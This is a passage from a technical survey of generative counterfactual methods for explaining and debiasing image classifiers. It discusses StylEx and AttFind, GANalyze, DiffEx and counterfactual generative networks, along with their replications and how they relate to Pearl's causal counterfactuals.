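Retraining on the generated images can improve the classifier's calibration even if the images are unfaithful and the classifier still relies on the wrong features. Each image's label is the target probability that the explainer was trying to produce from the *old* classifier. If that classifier treats maleness as evidence of a smile, the explainer may make a face more masculine, leave the mouth unchanged, and label the image "90% smiling". Retraining on this image would train the same bias into the classifier again, with a smoother boundary. To correct the bias, someone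 would first have to notice that the mouth had not changed and relabel the image.

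## StylEx: finding single attributes that move the classifier

Progressive exaggeration has one control, the requested probability, and adjusting it can change every cue the classifier uses. StylEx, which Lang's team built at Google, instead changes one small part of the generator's input at a time, measures how the target classifier's output responds, and keeps the changes with the largest effect. For an age classifier, this produces separate controls, such as one that adds glasses and another that whitens the hair, each with a measured effect on the probability of "old".

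### GANalyze: one direction for everything

The usual alternative is to look for a single direction in latent space that raises the score. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, did this to find out what makes a photograph memorable. They took a pretrained GAN and a network $A$ that predicts how well people will remember an image, and learned a direction $\theta$ along which a step of size $\alpha$ raises the prediction by $\alpha$:

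$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta))-A(G(z))-\alpha\big)^2\Big].$$

Moving along $\theta$ enlarged the main object, centred it, made it rounder or squarer, brightened the colours and removed clutter. Goetschalckx and colleagues then tested the images on people, who watched a stream of pictures and pressed a key when one repeated. In their regression, the odds of recognising a repeat were about 2.2 times as high at $\alpha=0.2$ as at $\alpha=-0.2$.

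Together, the changes make pictures more memorable, but the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributes. Size, brightness and centring each predicted recognition when tested separately, but because they rise together, this would happen even if only one of them mattered. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) replaces the single direction with several. Its memorability score rose more steeply than GANalyze's, with a slope of 0.90 against 0.52, but this doesn't show that each direction changes only one thing.

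### Style coordinates

StylEx takes its separate controls from the design of StyleGAN2, in which a small network turns the random code into an intermediate code of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator applies a linear map plus a constant to this code to compute its style coordinates, one for each of the layer's channels. Each coordinate scales the convolution weights for its channel.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 style coordinates in a StyleGAN2 that draws faces 1,024 pixels wide, including 3,040 that affect only colour. To compare how well the generator's different representations separate attributes, they generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with forty CelebA attribute classifiers and computed a disentanglement score, which reaches 1 if every coordinate controls at most one attribute. The random code scored 0.31, the intermediate code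 0.54 and the style coordinates 0.75.

Some coordinates control very fine details. For example, separate coordinates determine whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. Wu and colleagues looked for single coordinates that control each of 26 attributes. They found them for 16, including gender and grey hair, but not for the other ten, which include "young".

### Training the generator with the classifier

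An ordinary StyleGAN2 never receives any information about the target classifier, so it may not have a coordinate for the feature that the classifier uses. Lang's team therefore trained a new generator for each classifier, together with an encoder and a discriminator. The encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into an intermediate code. The classifier's output $f(x)$ is appended to that code, and the style vector is

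$$u=A\begin{bmatrix}E(x)\\ f(x)\end{bmatrix}+b .$$

From $u$ the generator draws a reconstruction $x'=G(u)$. Four losses are added together: the usual adversarial loss, a regularisation term from StyleGAN2, a reconstruction loss and a classifier loss. The last two are

$$L_{rec}=\|x'-x\|_1+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x)+\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1,$$

$$L_{cls}=D_{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big),$$

where LPIPS is a perceptual distance, like the one in DiVE's reconstruction loss.

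The classifier loss matters when the evidence for a label takes up little of the image. Suppose a photograph of a retina shows a few bright specks of disease, and the classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being diseased. A reconstruction without the specks would match the photograph at almost every pixel. But if the classifier gives the reconstruction a probability of 0.05, the classifier loss is 2.65, and the generator can reduce it by learning to draw the specks.

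StylEx and progressive exaggeration both use a Kullback–Leibler loss on the classifier's output. The target in progressive exaggeration is a new probability that the user requests, while StylEx uses the classifier's output for the original photograph. StylEx is not trained to generate counterfactual images and produces them only in the search that follows training.

### AttFind, the search for influential coordinates

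The search is called AttFind. To explain a class $y$, such as "old", it starts from images that the classifier puts in some other class. Let $h_y(x)$ be the classifier's logit for $y$ on image $x$, which is its raw score before conversion to a probability.

1. For every image and every style coordinate $k$, move the coordinate up and then down, redraw the image each time, and record the change in the logit, $\Delta=h_y(\tilde x)-h_y(x)$.
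2. Average $\Delta$ over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction. Discard any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. Remove the images for which that change raised the logit by more than a threshold $t$. The coordinate counts as having explained them.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining images, until none are left or the list has reached the desired length.

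(The printed algorithm joins the two stopping conditions with the wrong word, as the one for attribute-informed perturbation does, but the text makes the intention clear.)

The user chooses the step size. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation when showing StylEx's results to panels of medical experts. Step 1 is by far the slowest because it redraws every image twice for each of several thousand coordinates, while the later rounds only average the stored numbers again. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) modified the search to make it faster on chest X-rays.

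Removing images in step 4 keeps the list from filling up with coordinates that work on the same faces. Here is an invented example with four faces and a threshold of 1:

| Change | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Whiten hair | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Thin the eyebrows | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Glasses come first, and faces 1 and 2 are removed. On the remaining two faces, white hair averages 0.2 and eyebrows average 2.0, so eyebrows come second even though they had the lowest average at the start.

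However, the same step can hide a cue. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a classifier to accept a scene if the object is red or the floor is cyan. If one coordinate turns the object red and another turns the floor cyan, each alone flips every scene that has neither colour. AttFind would select one, count all the scenes as explained and stop, leaving out half of the rule, just as progressive exaggeration did. The second coordinate would still be in the table of effects from step 1, so a developer looking for hidden cues should read the whole table, not just the final list.

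Lang's team used two strategies to explain a single image. *Independent* selection ranks the attributes by their effect on that image and shows the strongest few in separate pictures. For one face in the paper, the five attributes chosen this way differ from the ones that matter most on average. *Subset* selection changes several attributes in the same picture, starting with the most influential and repeatedly adding the one that most increases the combined effect, until the label flips. For a diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect on the probability of "healthy" flipped the label when combined.

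### How often ten attributes are enough

Lang's team then took 1,000 random images for each classifier and counted how many they could make it classify differently by changing at most ten attributes. They tested three versions of the method. Two used a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. One of these chose coordinates by Wu and colleagues' method, which compares the average coordinate values of images with different labels, and the other used AttFind. The third version was the complete StylEx.

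| Classifier | Ordinary generator, coordinates chosen by label | Ordinary generator with AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

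On faces, nearly all of the gain comes from the search. The label-based method picks coordinates whose values differ between old and young faces, whether or not the classifier responds to them. AttFind changes each coordinate and measures the classifier's response. The comparison favors AttFind, which selects coordinates by roughly the quantity that the test measures, but that alone can hardly explain a rise from 16.9% to 93.0%. Training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point for either face classifier, which could be chance, so an ordinary StyleGAN2 can evidently already generate the features that these classifiers use.

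Lang's team also tested a classifier that detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The generator trained without the classifier drew only healthy eyes, so its flip rate of 0% reflects the generator's limits, not the classifier's behaviour. This is the clearest case so far of a change that the generator could not draw. With classifier-specific training, the generator drew the lesions and every image could be flipped.

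The ablation removes both the classifier loss and the classifier output that the generator takes as input, so it doesn't show which of them fixed the problem. Training the generator for a specific classifier also isn't the only solution. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a diffusion model that learned without a classifier from a large collection of retinal images, including diseased ones. The classifier guided it only when it generated the counterfactuals. Experts could not tell its colour photographs of retinas from real ones, and the images contained clinically meaningful lesions. The ordinary StyleGAN2's failure may therefore have more to do with that generator and its training data than with training without a classifier.

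Even a flip rate of 100% establishes only validity, because faint adversarial noise could also satisfy the classifier loss. The visible changes that the coordinates produce are better evidence. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, report that the top attributes for the retina classifier include hard exudates, a well-known sign of the disease, so noise is an unlikely explanation here.

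Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images. Changing forty flipped it on 94%. But forty changes are hardly a clear list of reasons, and they probably reduce image quality. *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication that trained smaller, low-resolution versions of StylEx on three data sets, found that FID worsened as more attributes were changed.

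### What the user study tested

Lang's team also tested whether people can recognise the attributes. Participants saw four short animations, each showing an image change as one style coordinate varied. The two on the left used the same coordinate, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right also used it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For perceived age, participants were correct 98.3% of the time with StylEx and 85% with the coordinates chosen by label. The corresponding figures were 96% and 78.3% for perceived gender, and 93.3% and 65% for cats and dogs.

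These scores show that people can tell the attributes apart, but not that each coordinate alters only one thing, since a coordinate that always added glasses and grey hair together would be very easy to match. The test also doesn't involve the classifier. For leaves, participants matched the label-based attributes about as well as StylEx's (0.91 and 0.916), although the label-based attributes flipped the classifier's decision on 14.6% of the images and StylEx's flipped it on 91.2%.

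In a second test, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. Because participants were asked only for the most prominent change, the test would have missed a weaker one that appeared with the glasses.

In *[Re] Explaining in Style*, van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) repeated both tests with 30 people each. The matching scores were similar to the original ones, at 0.978 for age and 0.94 for gender. In the description test, about 90% of participants used the same word for glasses, eyebrows and moustaches, but they disagreed about one coordinate, which van de Geijn and colleagues call skin colour: 37% used "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". This disagreement matters because van de Geijn and colleagues call the age classifier's top attribute "skin pigmentation". The pictures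 evidently could show a change in either skin colour or lighting, and a classifier that judges age by skin colour has a different fault from one that is sensitive to lighting.

### When an effect belongs to an attribute

Lang's team describe the average in step 2 as an estimate of an average causal effect, in Pearl's sense. This is right for the coordinate, because AttFind sets its value directly and leaves the other coordinates unchanged, so a difference in the classifier's output must come from the coordinate's effect on the picture. But the experiment is on the generator and the classifier, so its result is not evidence of how glasses relate to age in real people.

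Going from the coordinate to a named attribute takes a further step, which the linear model makes explicit. Let the attributes of an image be $a=Bu$, with $u$ the style vector, and let the classifier's score be $w^{\top}a$. Moving coordinate $k$ by an amount $d$ changes the attributes and the score by

$$\Delta a=d\,B_k,\qquad \Delta(w^{\top}a)=d\,w^{\top}B_k=d\sum_j w_jB_{jk},$$

where $B_k$ is the $k$-th column of $B$. If that column has a single nonzero entry, for glasses, then a change in the score means that the classifier uses glasses. If the coordinate also greys the hair slightly, a classifier that looks only at hair will respond as well, and a viewer may put it down to the glasses.

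The earlier searches changed the picture along $\Sigma w$, which added lipstick along with the smile. In StylEx, the covariance of the attributes is $\Sigma=B\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)\,B^{\top}$. Smiles and lipstick can occur together in the generated faces because their coordinates usually rise together, even if each coordinate controls only one of them. Changing the smile coordinate alone then adds a smile without lipstick, which is the advantage of StylEx over a search along one direction.

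Changing a single style coordinate can also introduce artefacts. For a classifier with two classes, the generator computes its thousands of style coordinates from 514 numbers, 512 from the encoder and two from the classifier. The style vectors that occur in training therefore occupy at most 514 dimensions of a much larger space, and changing one coordinate by itself almost always produces a vector outside that set. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they fitted style coordinates directly to photographs, where the fit was very close but later edits tended to produce unnatural artefacts. If visible artefacts appear when the classifier's decision flips, the classifier may be responding to them.

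How often a column of $B$ has just one entry is an empirical matter. Lang and Mosseri write that changing one attribute does not affect the others, which is stronger than the evidence. The disentanglement score of 0.75 is well short of 1, and it belongs to an ordinary StyleGAN2, not to a generator trained with a classifier. Wu and colleagues offer a more direct check, called attribute dependency. It changes a target attribute $t$ by a set amount and uses classifiers for $m$ other attributes to measure what else moved:

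$$\mathrm{AD}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1m\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right].$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the logit for attribute $i$, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the usual spread of that logit. Editing gender, grey hair and lipstick through single style coordinates changed other attributes less than two rival editing methods did, one of which added wrinkles along with grey hair. Lang's team did not report this measure for StylEx. A developer could compute it for each coordinate on the list, but it covers only attributes that have a classifier.

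### Replications and successors

Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt StylEx in another software framework and loaded the weights that Lang's team had released for the age classifier. They found the same top four attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. This confirms that AttFind works as described on that network, but it does not show whether a second generator, trained from scratch for the same classifier, would yield the same list. Van de Geijn's team could not test the benefit of classifier-specific training, because Lang's team had needed about a week on eight graphics processors to train StylEx. Their small runs on handwritten digits were unstable, and the run they report was effectively trained without a classifier, because the classifier they used labelled every digit an 8.

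*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, which avoids this training. A vision-language model generates a list of attributes from sample images, dividing broad ones such as "beard" into particular styles. A text-guided diffusion editor then applies each attribute to a set of images, and DiffEx ranks the attributes by the classifier's average score on the edited images. To save time, it examines the subtypes of only the highest-scoring attributes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one influential attribute was a collar, which made "dog" more likely. DiffEx also tests combinations of attributes. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both made it classify the face as much younger. StylEx's Subset selection could miss such a pair, because neither change has a large effect by itself.

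DiffEx attributes come with names, but DiffEx, like attribute-informed perturbation, cannot find a cue that is not on its list. Its edits are not cleanly separated either. Fifty people rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, and the average was 3.2 out of 5 for both faces and birds. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that entangled edits may distort the classifier's scores.

They also report that 35 participants correctly identified the edited attribute of a bird in 88.4% of cases with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. This difference is weak evidence about the images themselves, because DiffEx's participants saw the attribute's name next to the image and then chose from four answers, while StylEx's participants saw only the image.

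He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, keep StyleGAN2 but leave out the classifier. They split each image's code into a part common to two classes and a part specific to one, then exchange the specific parts. On brain scans with and without tumours, a separate classifier assigned 91.4% of the altered images to the intended class. The images show how the two classes differ in the data and would be the same for every classifier. He and Gori present this lower sensitivity to a classifier's biases as an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to find those biases. The images could still be useful alongside StylEx's. If a difference between the classes appears in He and Gori's images but no StylEx coordinate for it changes the classifier's output, then either the classifier does not use that difference or the StylEx generator cannot produce it.

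## Counterfactual generative networks: separate control of shape, texture and background

After training, StylEx searches thousands of style coordinates for separate controls, but a single coordinate may change more than one attribute. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) separate the controls before training. Their image generator, a counterfactual generative network (CGN), has one network for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. Each network takes its own class label, so a user can combine the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background in one image.

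Sauer and Geiger wanted to train better classifiers, not to explain existing ones. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a classifier can learn to recognise the pasture and then fail on a cow elsewhere. Training on pictures of cows against random backgrounds removes this shortcut. Researchers can also use the same pictures to test whether an existing classifier relies on the pasture.

### Structural causal models

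A structural causal model is a list of assignments that give each variable its value:

$$S_j:=f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j,U_j).$$

$\mathrm{PA}_j$ stands for the direct causes of $S_j$, and the noise $U_j$ for everything else that affects it. The noise variables are independent of one another. Each function $f_j$ is called a mechanism. An intervention replaces one assignment, for example by fixing $S_j$ at a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged. The mechanisms count as independent because changing one does not change the others.

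Parafita and Vitrià called generators causally blind because they found that the models lacked interventions. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference an intervention makes with moustaches. Conditioning on a moustache yields only men's faces, while intervening on the moustache also yields women with moustaches.

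For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Sauer and Geiger's model has four assignments:

$$M:=f_{shape}(Y_1,U_1),\quad F:=f_{text}(Y_2,U_2),\quad B:=f_{bg}(Y_3,U_3),\quad X:=C(M,F,B).$$

$M$ is a mask that marks where the object is, $F$ is a sheet of texture that fills the frame, $B$ is a background without an object, and $X$ is the finished picture. The $Y$s are class labels. The first three mechanisms are neural networks, but the composer $C$ is a fixed formula:

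$$X=M\odot F+(1-M)\odot B .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The image shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0.

It follows from the formula what each control can do to the picture. Changing one input and holding the other two fixed gives

$$\Delta X=\Delta M\odot(F-B),\qquad \Delta X=M\odot\Delta F,\qquad \Delta X=(1-M)\odot\Delta B .$$

Changing the texture alters only the object's pixels, and changing the background alters only the pixels around it. A change of shape is visible only where the texture and background differ, so the outline of a polar bear on snow would be almost invisible.

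The user draws the three labels independently, so shape, texture and background are uncorrelated in the generated pictures, however strongly they correlate in photographs. In the linear model, the entries of $\Sigma$ that link different factors are zero by design. This holds only if each network has learned its own factor and nothing else.

### Keeping each network to its own part

The formula alone can't ensure that. If the texture network generated a complete ostrich on grass and the mask were 1 everywhere, the composer would return a good image even though nothing had been separated. The training losses have to prevent this.

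All three networks start with the weights of BigGAN, a conditional GAN trained on ImageNet, and an unaltered BigGAN serves as the teacher. In each training step, the teacher generates an image from a noise vector $u$ and a label $y$. The three networks receive the same $u$ and $y$, and a reconstruction loss compares their composite with the teacher's image, both pixel by pixel ($L_1$) and by the internal features of a pretrained network ($L_{perc}$). Training the ImageNet version uses no real photographs and never mixes labels, so whether mixtures work depends on the other losses.

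**Shape.** The shape network draws a picture, and U2-Net, a pretrained network that finds the most eye-catching object in an image, turns it into a mask. One loss, $L_{binary}$, is the entropy of each mask value $m$,

$$-m\log_2 m-(1-m)\log_2(1-m),$$

which is 1 at $m=0.5$, about 0.47 at $m=0.9$ and zero at 0 and 1, so it favours a clean cut-out over a half-transparent one. A second loss keeps the mean mask value $\bar m$ between 0.1 and 0.9:

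$$L_{mask}=\max(0,\,0.1-\bar m)+\max(0,\,\bar m-0.9).$$

(The printed formula has 0.1 in both places, which would penalise every object that doesn't fill exactly a tenth of the frame, but Sauer and Geiger state the interval in words.)

**Texture.** The method cuts 36 patches of 15 by 15 pixels from the part of the composite where the mask values are highest, arranges them in a six-by-six grid and enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels. The loss $L_{text}$ compares the perceptual features of the texture network's output with those of this grid. A grid of ostrich patches is covered in feathers but has no ostrich outline or grass.

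**Background.** The loss $L_{bg}$ measures how much of a salient object U2-Net detects in the background network's output. During training, the object shrinks and disappears, and the background network learns to fill the gap.

The full objective is

$$L=100L_1+5L_{perc}+300L_{binary}+500L_{mask}+5L_{text}+2000L_{bg}.$$

Counterfactual generative networks don't need shape or texture labels, which is an advantage over attribute-informed perturbation. But they treat whatever U2-Net picks out as the shape. For elephants, this initially included parts of the trees, and Sauer and Geiger relied on further training of the shape network to make the elephant stand out more.

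### An ostrich with the texture of a strawberry

To make the picture described at the start, the user draws noise for the three networks and gives them the labels "ostrich", "strawberry" and "diving". The first returns a white ostrich silhouette on black, the second a sheet of red, seeded skin, and the third an underwater scene with no diver in it. Suppose that at one pixel near the edge of the neck the mask is 0.9, the strawberry sheet has the red, green and blue values (200, 30, 40), and the water has (0, 90, 160). The composer gives

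$$0.9\,(200,30,40)+0.1\,(0,90,160)=(180,36,52),$$

a slightly darker red. Further inside the neck the pixel is pure strawberry, and outside it is pure water.

Sauer and Geiger gave such a picture to an ordinary classifier that had correctly labelled a real ostrich, and it labelled the picture "strawberry". In this picture at least, texture outweighed both shape and background. Each of the three networks can take any of 1,000 labels, which gives a billion combinations, and new noise produces many pictures of each.

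The separation is not always clean. For a small object, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture sheet still shows large areas of sky. A large object can leave traces in the background, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger don't regard these traces as a problem, because the new object will cover them. That is probably good enough for training data. In a test of a classifier, however, a small new object might leave the snout visible, and a tester would then wrongly attribute the answer "dog" to the background.

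### A good score for a generator that separates nothing

Images that combine different classes don't resemble anything in ImageNet, so Sauer and Geiger measured realism only on composites with the same label for shape, texture and background. They used the Inception Score, which is high when a pretrained classifier is confident about each image and its predictions vary across the set. They then removed one loss at a time.

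| Loss removed | Inception Score | Mean mask value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 |

BigGAN itself scores 202.9. The two incomplete versions that failed to separate the factors come close to this score. Without the texture loss, the mask spreads over nearly the whole frame and the texture network reproduces BigGAN's image. The background network does the same when the background loss is removed, because the mask shrinks to almost nothing. The complete model scores more than a third lower than BigGAN but allows separate control of shape, texture and background.

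The mean mask value is not a reliable warning, though. In *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment without the texture loss and found a mean of 0.4, which looks acceptable. But when they inspected the texture sheets, they found that the networks had failed to separate texture from background, which neither number had revealed.

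The scores are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend on how many pictures are used, and Sauer and Geiger don't report that number. Bagad and colleagues roughly matched the published values with 2,000 pictures. In *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) kept adding pictures from the published CGN until its score levelled off at 198.

### Training a classifier to ignore a factor

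An invariant classifier, as Sauer and Geiger use the term, gives the same answer when the factors it should ignore change. To make one that goes by shape, they train a classifier $r$ on mixed pictures and count only the shape label as correct:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y_1,\,r(x(y_1,y_2,y_3))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy. The texture label $y_2$ and the background label $y_3$ are drawn independently of $y_1$, so they contain no information about the right answer, and relying on them can only produce errors.

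The first tests used three versions of MNIST with planted shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, each digit class has its own colour. Double-colored MNIST adds a background colour for each class, and Wildlife MNIST uses striped textures for the digits and veined ones for the backgrounds. The test images break these links, so only the digit's shape predicts the label. The generator for these small images needs no pretrained networks. It replaces the background network with a second texture network, and both texture networks shuffle patches of their output so that no digit shape remains.

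| Trained with | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original images and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original images and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The middle row is a control, and it shows that extra synthetic images don't help if they repeat the correlations of the originals. Unlike an ordinary VAE or GAN, the CGN can draw a green zero even if every zero in its training data is red, because the network that draws the zero doesn't control its colour.

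Sauer and Geiger also compared their method with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for cues that predict the label equally well in several data sets. With five data sets, IRM reached 78.9% on Double-colored and 76.8% on Wildlife MNIST. But IRM has to discover which cue is stable, while the CGN classifier is trained from the start to use shape.

In a further experiment on Double-colored MNIST, they dropped this advantage. They trained one classifier for each factor and tested all three on data in which colour predicted the label in 90%, 95% or 100% of cases. The background-colour classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation, from 82.5% to 90.2%, so it did better than the shape classifier when the correlation was strong. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85% throughout, and this stability identifies shape as the reliable cue.

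### Shape bias and the background gap on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger gave a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, three output layers on top of a shared network. On mixed pictures, each output layer learns the label of one factor (shape, texture or background). On real photographs, the model averages the three outputs. Each training batch is half real and half generated images.

Shape bias measures how much a classifier relies on shape when shape and texture indicate different classes. The test images come from a collection made without a CGN, in which each image of one class has the texture of another. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.39%. The new classifier's shape output has a shape bias of 54.82%, its texture output 16.67% and its background output 22.89%.

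Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.13% to 73.98% when the three outputs were averaged. The shape bias of 54.82% is for the shape output alone, so the results don't show that one classifier achieves both figures. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks gives a higher shape bias, 81.37%, but lowers accuracy to 60.18%.

The background gap measures how much a classifier relies on the background. The test pictures show objects from nine broad classes, pasted either onto the background of another picture of the same class or onto a random background. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

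| Trained with | Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Only pictures with random backgrounds | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The gap fell by 4.0 points, 2.8 from lower accuracy with matching backgrounds and 1.2 from higher accuracy with random ones. A classifier that stops using a helpful clue can be expected to lose some accuracy, but one that had become worse at recognising animals could show the same loss. The 1.2-point rise is better evidence of the intended effect, but it is small. The gap also means little by itself. The classifier in the last row has almost no gap, yet it is less accurate with random backgrounds than the ordinary ResNet-50.

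### What the reproductions found

Both reproduction teams confirmed the MNIST results when they used the generators that Sauer and Geiger had released. Ankit and colleagues' classifiers reached accuracies of 97.0% on Colored, 92.3% on Double-colored and 88.4% on Wildlife MNIST with these generators, but 69.0%, 88.5% and 72.9% when the team trained its own with the published settings. A likely reason is that masks can collapse during training. In Bagad and colleagues' runs, some masks became a black disc with a white border and never recovered. After they added a loss that penalises mask pixels near the edge of the frame, average accuracy on Colored MNIST was 89.8%. Users who train a new generator may therefore not get a good one at the first attempt.

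The ImageNet results are less settled because neither team had the resources to train classifiers on the full dataset. Both used a subset of about 35,000 training photographs instead of more than a million. Bagad and colleagues found a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape output and 20.5% for the texture output, similar to the original pattern. Their background gap was 4.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary classifier, but accuracy on random backgrounds was only 68.3%, more than ten points below the ordinary classifier.

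The new classifier did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on all three harder image collections also tested. On sketches, for example, it scored 11.8%, compared with 24.1% for the ResNet-50. The small training set may be more to blame than the generated pictures, but the study lacked a fair control, which would have been a classifier trained further on the same 35,000 photographs without any CGN images.

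Ankit and colleagues found no gain in shape bias, which was 47.0% for the shape output and 48.1% for their baseline. But their new classifier correctly labelled only 11.4% of ordinary test photographs, against 73.1% for the baseline, so its training had evidently gone wrong and the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

### Testing a classifier that already exists

The methods covered so far use the target classifier to guide the search, train the generator or at least rank the edits. A CGN doesn't use it at all. It also has no encoder, so it can't take a query image and show what would have changed that image's label. Bagad and colleagues describe the two kinds of method as complementary. For example, a counterfactual explanation might change a classifier's label from black bear to polar bear just by putting snow behind the animal, which would show that the classifier relies on the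 background. Training on CGN images could then help to reduce that reliance.

CGN pictures can also do the exposing. A tester generates $N$ pictures with independently drawn labels, runs the target classifier $f$ on them, and counts how often its answer matches the label of each factor:

$$r_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb 1\big[f(x_i)=y_{k,i}\big],\qquad k\in\{\text{shape},\text{texture},\text{background}\}.$$

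A classifier that ignored the background would match the background label only by chance, about once in 1,000 pictures on ImageNet. If a classifier matches it much more often, something the background network draws is affecting its answers. The pictures are generated without using the classifier, so the same set can test any number of classifiers, and differences between their scores can't come from differences in the pictures.

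Low shares are harder to interpret, because a classifier that uses both shape and texture can match neither label on mixed pictures. For example, it might answer "ostrich" only when both shape and texture are an ostrich's. To test for this, one can start from a picture whose shape, texture and background labels are all "ostrich", keep the noise fixed, and change one label at a time. If changing only the texture label changes the answer, the classifier relies on texture, alone or in combination with shape or background.

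This comes closer to a controlled test than the earlier methods did, but it has limits. Colour is part of the texture sheet, so the test can't distinguish a classifier that relies on colour from one that relies on feathers. The method also has no separate control for the object's pose or the lighting. An ostrich with strawberry skin is so unlike any photograph that the classifier's answer may not reflect what it does with real ostriches. This objection applies less to changing only the background, since an ostrich on a beach is unusual but possible.

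### Are these counterfactuals in Pearl's sense?

For Pearl, a counterfactual concerns one particular case that has already happened. Komanduri and colleagues set out his three steps, which can be applied to a photograph of an ostrich on a plain and the question of how it would have looked under water:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the noise behind this photograph, meaning whatever gave this ostrich its pose and plumage.
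2. *Action.* Change the background label to "diving" and leave the other assignments alone.
3. *Prediction.* Run the model again with the inferred noise.

If a mechanism $x=f(\epsilon,\mathrm{pa})$ can be inverted, where $\mathrm{pa}$ are the causes of the image and $\epsilon$ is its noise, the three steps reduce to

$$\epsilon=f^{-1}(x,\mathrm{pa}),\qquad \tilde x=f(\epsilon,\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}),$$

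with $\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}$ for the causes after the change. Without the first step, the result is an ostrich under water, but some other ostrich. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) makes the same point about diffusion models: only abduction ensures that the rest of the image still matches the original.

For a photograph, a CGN can carry out the second and third steps but not the first, which is inferring the noise. For an image the CGN generated itself, the noise is already known, so the first step is unnecessary. Keeping that noise and changing one label gives a proper counterfactual within the generator's own causal model. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) defines counterfactuals inside generative networks similarly. Such a counterfactual shows what the generator would have produced, which may differ from what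 a camera would have recorded.

Sauer and Geiger don't always use "counterfactual" the same way. They define counterfactual images as those that keep the noise while the labels change, and they found that classifiers performed better when trained on several such images per noise vector instead of one. Elsewhere they describe drawing fresh noise as well as a fresh label for each network. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts CGN samples as counterfactual only if the mechanisms share their noise, and otherwise as interventional. Komanduri and colleagues list the method's counterfactual inference as "heuristic", in contrast to methods that compute the three steps analytically.

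Other image generators do include abduction. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) compares several that use the encoder of a VAE or a GAN to infer an image's noise. Such models can also be tested in two ways that a CGN can't. An intervention that changes nothing should return the original image, and undoing an intervention should restore it (*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, 2025).

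For testing a classifier, however, an isolated change is more useful than a realistic prediction, as with the face whose hair alone turns grey. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) call a method "deterministic" if it sets the chosen variables and holds all the others fixed, and "causal" if the change spreads to the variables they affect. A CGN is deterministic in this sense. Ibrahim and colleagues found that causal methods can be better for adding synthetic medical images to training data, a purpose for which plausible combinations matter more than isolated changes.

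### When three factors are not enough

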